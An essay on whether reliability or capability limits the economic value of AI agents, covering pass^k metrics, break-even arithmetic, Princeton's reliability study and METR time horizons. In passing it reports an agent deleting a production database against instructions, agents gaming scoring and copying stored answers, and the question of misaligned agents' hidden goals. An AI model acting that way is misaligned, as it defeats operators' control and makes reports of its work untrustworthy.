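# Reliability and capability as limits on the economic value of AI agents

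## What reliability is and how it bears on the value of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools over many steps to complete a task. A language model by itself takes in and produces text, but an agent can also search files, run code, query a database or send a message. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one. To change a customer's flight, for example, an agent might look up the booking, read the airline's policy, ask the customer which of two dates they prefer, cancel the old reservation and make a new one.

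To work as an agent, a model needs a scaffold, which is a program that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, also calls this an "agent harness". The guide points out that any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together. Scores can change when only the scaffold changes. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a scaffold for software work, reports a success rate of 62.2% with the model Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of 89 technical tasks at the command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, reached about 58% with the same model. The higher figure comes from the makers of the scaffold that achieved it, so the gap of about four points is suggestive at most.

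Success here means a result in the world. An agent that reports booking a flight has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent does those things, and how limited the harm is when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws this four-part definition from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and builds twelve metrics on it.

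Their invented examples illustrate the four parts. An airline agent that approves a refund three times out of five and refuses it twice, for the same customer and policy, lacks consistency. An agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM" lacks robustness. A code-review agent that claims 90% confidence in its warnings but is right 55% of the time lacks predictability, because nobody can use its stated confidence to decide when to trust it. To illustrate the harm of failures, they imagine two file-management agents, each with 80% accuracy, one of which occasionally misnames a folder while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

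An older, stricter engineering definition of reliability is the chance that a system will do its job without failing for a set time under stated conditions. This definition assumes agreement on what counts as a failure, a known distribution of demands on the system, and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these assumptions yet holds for language-model agents. An agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route, it can meet web pages and instructions that no designer listed in advance, and the software around it keeps changing. Their four parts of reliability are therefore a working measure, not a guarantee of the kind required to certify an aircraft. They also leave out deliberate attacks on the agent and whether its goals are the right ones.

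### Two agents with the same average

Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) report only the average success rate. Suppose two agents both average 80% on ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same eight and never the other two, while Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8. The average does not distinguish them, but an operator using both would soon notice the difference.

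Two measures show how agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Testers average each measure over the tasks in a benchmark. Suppose agent A always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while agent B has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task. With five attempts per task, agent A scores 80% on both measures. Agent B's pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97%.

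Which agent is better depends on the work. A programmer with good automated tests can run agent B five times and keep an attempt that passes. A hotel can't do that with bookings, because each attempt changes real records and a failed one leaves errors in them. Agent A is better for the hotel, provided somebody knows which two tasks not to give it. Pass@k comes from code generation, where tests can identify a good answer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for customer service, where every customer expects the right outcome. In their retail tasks, GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

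Nobody observes these probabilities directly, so testers estimate them from a finite number of runs. If an agent succeeds c times in n runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs, for instance, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, which makes the estimate of pass^2 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, which makes the estimate of pass@2 100%. Small numbers of runs can mislead in both directions. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes, a task with no observed success may still have a true success probability above zero. And agent B would pass any given task five times out of five in a third of cases, so five clean runs do not prove that a task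 is one the agent always solves.

Real agents fall between types A and B. In the *KISS Sorcar* experiment, an agent attempted each of 89 tasks five times. It solved 39 tasks every time, failed 19 every time and had mixed results on 31. A type B agent with the same 62.2% average success rate would have solved about eight tasks every time and failed about one every time. Much of the tested agent's failure therefore came from tasks it failed every time, but a substantial part varied from run to run.

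This is also why one can't work out pass^k by multiplying a benchmark average by itself. Anthropic illustrates the measure with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so has a 42% chance of passing three trials in a row. That calculation works for a single task, or for an agent like B. Claude Opus 5.5 averages 69% on single attempts in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial audit work. Multiplication would give a pass^8 of 5%, but the measured figure is 44%.

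On the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same average success rate, 44% of single attempts. Sol succeeds on all five of five attempts for 20% of tasks (pass^5), compared with 16% for Astra. Astra succeeds at least once in five attempts for 72% of tasks (pass@5), compared with 63% for Sol. Astra can therefore do more of the tasks, while Sol is somewhat more consistent. These differences are modest, but a ranking by average success would not show them.

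The spread is much wider on other benchmarks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times each on 467 tasks in which an agent must send requests to simulated business software. Every model completed between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once (pass@5), but the share completed all five times (pass^5) ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The researchers work at Postman, which sells tools for this sort of software, and the tasks are synthetic. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business workflows, such as refunds and insurance claims. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and every time on only 11%, with an average success rate of 52%. Some of that inconsistency comes from outside the agent, because a language model played the customer and its wording changed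 between runs, as real customers' wording does.

### What handing over a task is worth

Success rates become an economic matter once failures have a price. Let p be the agent's success rate on a task, b the benefit of a success, L the loss from a failure that nobody detects, and m the cost of checking the work. The expected value of handing over the task is then

V = p·b − (1 − p)·L − m.

The formula leaves out the price of running the agent, which is often small compared with the other terms. In the *KISS Sorcar* experiment, an attempt cost 90 cents on average. Without checking, m is zero, and V is positive only when p exceeds L / (b + L). For a task with a benefit of $100, if an undetected failure costs $900, as it might when an agent pays the wrong supplier, delegation is worthwhile only above a success rate of 90%. If a failure costs $50, perhaps because someone has to redo a rough summary,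 the threshold is 33%.

| Success rate p | Value per task, L = $900 | Value per task, L = $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$400 | $25 |
| 80% | −$100 | $70 |
| 90% | $0 | $85 |
| 95% | $50 | $92.50 |
| 99% | $90 | $98.50 |

An agent with an 80% success rate earns $70 a task in the job where failures cost $50. It would lose $100 a task in the job where they cost $900, so a sensible firm would not use it and its value there is zero. Each additional percentage point of success adds (b + L)/100 to V, which is $1.50 in the first job and $10 in the second. But in the second job the firm gains nothing until the success rate passes 90%, so an improvement from 50% to 80% would look impressive on a benchmark without changing the firm's decision.

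If a failure costs $900, delegating all ten tasks to either agent A or agent B loses $1,000 on average. An operator who knows which two tasks A fails can withhold them and delegate the other eight, on which p is 100%, for a gain of $800. The operator can't do this with B, whose success rate is 80% on every task, so without checks B is worth nothing in this job. A's $800 advantage depends both on its failures being confined to two tasks and on the operator knowing which two, and without that knowledge A is worth no more than B.

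L should be read with some caution because it averages failures that may differ enormously. The folder-naming agent and the document-deleting agent have the same p, and a single value of L can also cover both a thousand trivial errors and one ruinous one. A firm that could not survive the ruinous error has reason not to use the agent even when V is positive. Rabanser and colleagues leave the harm of failures out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would do well on an average.

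The cost of an undetected failure depends heavily on whether anyone checks the work first. In augmentation, a person reviews the output before it takes effect, as when a programmer reads suggested code before accepting it, while in automation nobody does. A reviewer who caught every failure would reduce L to almost nothing, at a cost of m. If that review costs $30, the 80% agent that lost $100 a task in the expensive job now yields 0.8 × $100 − $30 = $50, and the break-even success rate drops from 90% to 30%. Actual reviewers miss errors, and their time can cost more than the agent saves, so the real improvement is smaller and sometimes disappears. Still, augmentation tolerates more error than automation because someone reviews the output. *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same research by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, describes augmentation tools as getting a reliability "discount".

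A chatbot's mistakes can cost a company money when no one reviews its answers. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Relying on that answer, he bought a full-fare ticket. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay damages. An employee could have corrected the answer before the customer saw it.

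Success also depends on how long a task is. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled human would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports the 50% time horizon, which *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes as the task duration at which single-attempt success drops to half. A 50% success rate would be enough for the $50 job above but far too low for the $900 one.

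This raises three questions about current agents. The first is what limits their value. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the gap between capability and reliability helps explain why agents have had only gradual economic effects while their benchmark scores climbed. A rival view is that agents are still not capable enough and that reliability will follow as they improve, and another is that the main obstacle lies in firms themselves, their data and their costs. The second question is whether an unreliable agent is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its operator does not want, or only makes mistakes. Unreliability and misalignment are distinct, since an agent may be consistent, robust and well calibrated (right as often as its stated confidence implies) and still have the wrong goals. The third question is whether training a misaligned agent to be more reliable would remove its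 wrong goals, hide them, expose them or make them stronger.

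## The view that unreliability is the main limit

In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, what would best explain it if language models had created little economic value by 2030. Sutskever thought this outcome unlikely, but his explanation was poor reliability. People would "still have to look over the answers and double-check everything", which would limit what the systems could earn. Patel suggested that the technology would then be mature, with only its reliability in doubt. Sutskever replied that an unreliable technology is, in some sense, not mature.

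His answer is based on how checking limits an agent's value. In the earlier example of a $100 task with a $30 review, even an agent that never failed would be worth only $70 a task until its operator trusted it enough to drop the review. The firm also couldn't hand over more tasks than its staff had time to review. On this view, the large gains begin when firms stop reviewing the work, which they will do only when failures become very rare or predictable enough to avoid.

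### The march of nines

Sutskever compared language models to self-driving cars. He said that a Tesla seemed able to do everything a driver does, but its reliability still had to improve a great deal. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, developed the comparison in an interview with Patel in October 2025. Karpathy sets a high standard for agents. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy has in mind something like an employee or intern a company would hire.

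Karpathy described a 1986 demonstration at Carnegie Mellon University in which a truck drove itself. Around 2014, he took a faultless ride in a car from Waymo, a self-driving company, and thought the product was close. It took many more years, and he still regards it as unfinished. He explains this by counting reliability in "nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

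If each nine of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9%) takes the same effort E, the failure rate after a total effort e is 10^(−e/E). A demonstration that works 90% of the time takes effort E, and turning it into a product that works 99.9% of the time takes another 2E.

Each further nine adds less value than the last. In the earlier job where an undetected failure costs $900, the second nine raises the value of an unchecked task from zero to $90. The third adds $9 and the fourth 90 cents, so a firm could reasonably stop at two. An agent needs 99.9% reliability to break even only where a failure costs about a thousand times what a success earns. Karpathy's argument therefore applies only to jobs with very expensive failures. He thinks serious software development is one of them, since a single mistake can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. He exempts "vibe coding", the casual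 writing of programs by prompting a model.

Patel objected that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Moving an agent into a new occupation might then be like moving a working car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that today's models already provide so much of what is needed, because language models still make many mistakes and have many gaps. He also suspected that remote operators help driverless cars more than passengers realise, although he admitted that he had no inside knowledge of Waymo. If he is right, some automation that looks complete still requires paying a person to watch it.

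Neither man offered measurements. The claim that each additional nine of reliability takes equal effort is an engineer's impression from one long project. It also leaves open whether general progress in language models can provide the added reliability in every occupation at once.

### How the Princeton study measures reliability

The most thorough attempt to measure reliability comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who published the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They divide their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

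| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and the number of calls are between runs |
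| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after harmless changes of format, such as a renamed field |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio after a rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success received higher confidence than a failure |
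| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Outcome consistency matters most for the comparison of agents A and B, which both averaged 80%. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its score for that task is

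(2p − 1)²,

and the metric is the average over all tasks. The score is 1 when every run has the same outcome and 0 when the runs split evenly. Agent A scores 1, because its outcomes never vary, and agent B, with p = 0.8 on every task, scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

The score of 0.36 assumes that testers know B's true success rate, but they see only a few runs. With five runs per task, some unanimous results occur by luck, and B's expected score rises to about 0.49. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2. The metric therefore somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic agents when runs are few. It also measures whether runs agree rather than whether they succeed, so an agent that fails a task every time gets the highest score for that task.

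Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall score as the equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability. They report safety separately.

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically answer more than 90% correctly. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer and changes records in a database. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

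Each agent attempted each task five times. The team set randomness to zero in models that allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. The team used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. It also introduced faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into a fifth of the tool calls, and changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" in a flight record. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. The team then used GPT-4o to check the record of the run for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and to grade their severity.

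### What two years of new models changed

In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy rose steeply over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, though all the newly added models were noticeably more accurate. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

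Calibration clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and in some of the latest models got worse. An agent's average confidence can therefore match its success rate of about 80% without indicating which tasks it will fail. Across both benchmarks, discrimination scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.54, so its stated confidence would be almost no help to an operator who wanted to send only its doubtful answers to a reviewer.

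Rabanser and colleagues found a "what but not when" pattern in agents' consistency. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders, which makes their work harder to audit. The cost of a run also varied considerably, mostly on GAIA. On safety, recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Surprisingly, the agents coped well with broken tools, while rewording the request hurt several of them. Most scores for robustness to faults are close to 1, and those for prompt robustness range from 0.76 to 0.96. But the fault test may have been easy. In the study's code outline, the test program retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiment ran that way, only about one fault in ten reached the agent, affecting about 2% of its tool calls.

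A harsher test gave a very different result. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares tasks with and without hazards in the agent's surroundings, across 16 models and more than 200,000 runs. It reports that the five models that scored best without hazards fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were present. Robustness to faults is therefore still an unsolved problem, despite the near-perfect scores.

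The Princeton tests also showed that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which seems to count against waiting for larger models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to do a task. Wan and colleagues found the opposite in their tests on simulated business software. For leading models, the share of tasks completed in all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate. For two small models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, the gaps were 14.6 and 26.3 points.

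The difference probably arises because outcome consistency gives a weak model credit for failing the same hard questions every time, while pass^5 does not. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, even the weakest model completed most tasks at least once, so its failures appeared as variation between attempts.

The tracker's scores fit this explanation. Its least accurate agent, which succeeds 16.7% of the time, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The ten agents with accuracy between about 28% and 71% score lower, from 0.55 to 0.73, and the four more accurate agents score from 0.81 to 0.87. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because an agent with 16.7% accuracy cannot score below 0.44 however erratic it is, whereas one with 50% accuracy can score zero. An operator gains nothing from an agent that fails consistently, but the most capable agents in the tracker are also the most consistent.

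### How much weight the scores can bear

The contrast between steep gains in accuracy and flat reliability depends partly on the scales used. Across the 15 agents, a rise in accuracy from 17% to 80% looks far larger than a rise in reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. But the failure rate falls by a factor of about four and the shortfall from perfect reliability by a factor of about 2.4, so reliability still lags, but by less. The overall reliability score also includes robustness metrics that were already near their ceiling and had little room to rise.

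The overall score is also less separate from accuracy than its designers intended. The two have a correlation of about 0.92 in the tracker's figures. Part of this correlation is built in, because an agent that always claims 100% confidence receives a Brier score exactly equal to its accuracy. Predictability, which consists of the Brier score alone, accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the highest and lowest overall scores. The lag could be larger or smaller with different weights. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their choice of metrics and weights is partly subjective, but say they fixed the list of metrics before running the experiments so that their hypothesis could not influence it.

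Two benchmarks are a narrow base for a claim about agents in general. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task changes an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points. The team also used only one scaffold per benchmark, although the choice of scaffold can affect results. On Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard run by the same group, Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better on CORE-Bench with a scaffold built on Claude Code that the group, after also correcting some grading errors, declared the benchmark solved. The reliability study has not yet included Claude Code or OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, which are among the tools programmers use.

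The safety scores depend on judgements by GPT-4o, a 2024 model that makes mistakes. Setting randomness to zero may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in use, since an agent sometimes needs a different setting to reach its best accuracy.

The final version also corrected an error that several readers had spotted in the preprint. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs scored no better than an even split. The corrected formula gives four successes in five runs a score of 0.36. The preprint had exaggerated how inconsistent the agents were. The team also audited the GAIA scaffold, found that agents could get the correct answers from a stored file or from copies on the web, and blocked both routes. It also added a missing component, without which agents had failed every task with an Excel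 spreadsheet. These flaws could have distorted consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that copies an answer will tend to succeed every time and one that cannot open a file will always fail. The broad finding survived the corrections, which makes it more credible.

### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from capability because agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They are answering the objection that one could instead wait for capability to rise, since an agent that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent and could rightly claim complete confidence. That argument holds only at perfect accuracy. Below it, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as agents A and B do, and only A's operator can withhold the failing tasks or repair their cause.

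The tracker's data partly support this reply. Three agents with accuracy between 49.9% and 52.8% have overall reliability scores from 0.73 to 0.80, and the least accurate of the three is not the least reliable. The three most accurate agents, at 79% to 80%, have a narrower range of reliability scores, from 0.84 to 0.86. These three differ more on particular metrics, such as discrimination, than on the overall score.

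In late November 2026 the tracker had no scores for models newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but other benchmarks cover their successors. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, includes five runs per task by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and Astra in 23.4%. Astra earned full credit on all five runs for more tasks (15, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5), but Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on more tasks (47, compared with 36 for Astra). In the business workflows of Li and colleagues, Astra ranked fifth by average success, at 58.3%, but second by the share of tasks it completed in all 20 attempts, at 46.9%. Newer and far more capable models thus still differ in reliability in ways that their average scores don't show.

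Repeated runs also show how much an agent's success can depend on luck. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a version of Claude Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. A benchmark that ran each task once could have recorded either a pass or a failure on each of the other 12.

The evidence that reliability is the main limit is weaker than the evidence that it is a separate quality. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* divides the losses caused by hazards into capability losses, where a model no longer solves a task on any of its attempts, and reliability losses, where it still solves the task on some attempts but not all. All 13 models that made four attempts lost more capability than reliability. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of tasks on a single attempt without hazards, but only 44% with them, even when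 the best of four attempts counted. Four attempts may miss a small chance of success, so the division is rough, but more consistent behaviour alone would not have recovered most of that loss.

Coding agents show both kinds of failure. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3, a serious lack of consistency. Many of the same agents also failed about half the tasks on all three attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests decisions in multi-stage analytical work, and in one group of its tasks the right decision is to depart from the planned route. Eleven of 13 agents did not get any of these tasks right all three times, and their failures recurred across attempts. An agent that fails this way is consistently wrong, so its operator needs it to become more capable at that kind of decision or needs to avoid giving it such decisions.

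The argument for reliability as the main limit is strongest for automation. In their plain-language account of the study, Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably 1% of the time is not reliable enough to work alone when the stakes are high. They say such uses require three to five nines, or 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a United States government agency, gives the same range for uses that could endanger critical infrastructure or public safety, and adds that no current agent comes close.

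Failure rates in the tracker range from 83% for the weakest agent to 20% for the strongest, a difference of about 0.6 of a nine. Going from 20% to 0.1%, the lower end of the stated requirement, would take another 2.3 nines, or almost four more improvements of that size. If Karpathy is right about the work each nine takes, each of these improvements would take at least as much work as the one before. However, benchmark tasks are more varied than many real jobs, and an agent confined to a narrow, well-tested job could start much closer to the requirement.

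By the break-even formula, however, a requirement of three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) implies that a failure costs about a thousand to a hundred thousand times what a success earns. That may be true of running a chemical plant, but it is not true of most office work. In the $900 job, an agent at 99% already earns nine-tenths of what a perfect one would, and the pattern of its failures hardly matters. The reply to the objection therefore remains strong for dangerous work and for agents at today's accuracy, but it weakens for ordinary work as accuracy approaches 99%.

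None of these measurements includes wages, sales or output. Rabanser and colleagues only infer the link to the economy, and they count reliability as one possible reason among several. Incidents show that unreliability can do damage. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and a chatbot run by New York City gave different and incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked the same question. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given warning of both failures, but they judged this afterwards and did not test either system. Such incidents explain why a firm might hold back, but they do not show how many firms do so for this reason.

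Rabanser and colleagues also note that extending the early results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because, like Karpathy, they assume each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the one before. They leave open whether general methods, such as more trial-and-error training or more computation per task, will improve every part of reliability together, or whether each part will need its own slow work.

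## The view that reliability follows from capability

The main evidence that reliability improves without separate work on it comes from METR. In its tests, agents' 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at a similar pace. METR therefore expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). On this view, reliability is capability measured against a stricter threshold, so a firm that needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time can wait until the 80% horizon reaches the length of its tasks.

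### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to a few very slow ones. Because these people know little about a task beforehand, a two-hour task is two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code might need much less.

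Each agent attempts each task six times. METR's staff review suspicious runs, because an agent that games the scoring can appear to have a longer horizon. They then fit a curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate p is 50%. p is 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β).

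The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, so if β stays the same across models, both horizons double together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. That ratio corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and therefore succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. In the $900 job, it needs 90% to break even without checks. If its 50% horizon doubles to ten hours, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises to 88%, and a second doubling raises it to 93%. The agent breaks even after about 1.4 doublings, which takes less than six months at one doubling every four months, even if nobody works specifically on reliability.

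The same curve can be used to estimate how long each of Karpathy's nines takes. Once an agent rarely fails at a task, each doubling of its horizon cuts the remaining failure rate by about 45%, so another nine, which is a tenfold cut, takes almost four doublings, or about 15 months. Karpathy's team at Tesla took five years to gain two or three nines. Both accounts make each nine equally hard, but on METR's curve the nines come from general progress, and they come faster. This estimate extrapolates the curve well beyond the success rates METR reports. METR publishes no 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

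### The two series

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR revised its task set, expanding it from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the revised set, the horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

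METR's January release lists 50% horizons for both sets of tasks. The 80% horizons come from secondary accounts of METR's results. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the 80% horizons for o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and its confidence interval. For Claude Mythos Preview, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the 80% horizon from METR's chart, and Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives the 50% horizon as sixteen hours. Brackets in the table show confidence intervals.

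| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, revised tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | – |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | 20 min, original tasks |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) | 20 min, original tasks |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | 25 min, original tasks |
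| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | 27 min, original tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 h (5–66 h) | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | about 16 h | about 4 h, revised tasks |

METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its current figures for the older models differ somewhat from these.

If the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon, it should reach any given length about 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does, or roughly nine months at one doubling every four months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about three and a half hours on the revised tasks. By Naam's figure, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. The best agent had succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly this length, and less than a year later a newer agent succeeded about four times in five.

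### Whether the 80% horizon lagged

Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to reconcile with this view. On the original tasks, its 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. Its 50% horizon was almost eleven times its 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The Decoder concluded that the model's advantage was mainly on longer tasks. Taken literally, the reported figures also imply that Opus 4.5 would be less reliable than GPT-5 on tasks shorter than about 20 minutes, where the two models' fitted curves cross.

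The intervals are too wide to support such an exact reading. On the original tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 could be anywhere from under two hours to 21 hours. A value of two and a quarter hours, which is within that range, would restore the usual ratio of five. METR had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more at the time, so success or failure on a few of them could move the 50% horizon a long way, while the 80% horizon falls among much shorter tasks.

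Secondary reports of METR's later figures give Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes, a ratio of six. For Opus 4.6 they give about 12 hours and 70 minutes, a ratio of ten. The 80% figures are less well documented than the 50% ones. If they are right, the lag of Opus 4.5 mostly disappears on the revised tasks and a similar lag appears with Opus 4.6. But METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the true value could be just under six hours, which would again give a ratio of five. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

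For the next model, Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks, so the true 50% horizon may be longer and the ratio larger. Still, the 80% horizon reached four hours, which it would not have done if it had stalled. Most likely, the 50% figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were too high, and the 80% horizon kept growing at a fairly steady pace. It is also possible that the 80% horizon did lag briefly, since a model can improve on long tasks while still making careless errors on short ones.

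Task lengths are also uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the revised set and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be biased if METR timed its hardest tasks on its most able people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they should, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart suggests. The rate of growth is therefore much better established than the claim that a particular agent can do five or twelve hours of work.

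### Average success is only part of reliability

Marcus objects that a graph with a 50% success threshold does not address reliable performance "at all". He accepts that the 80% graph has the same general shape, at a much lower level, but points out that there are no data at 95% or 99% and no guarantee that the trend holds at those thresholds.

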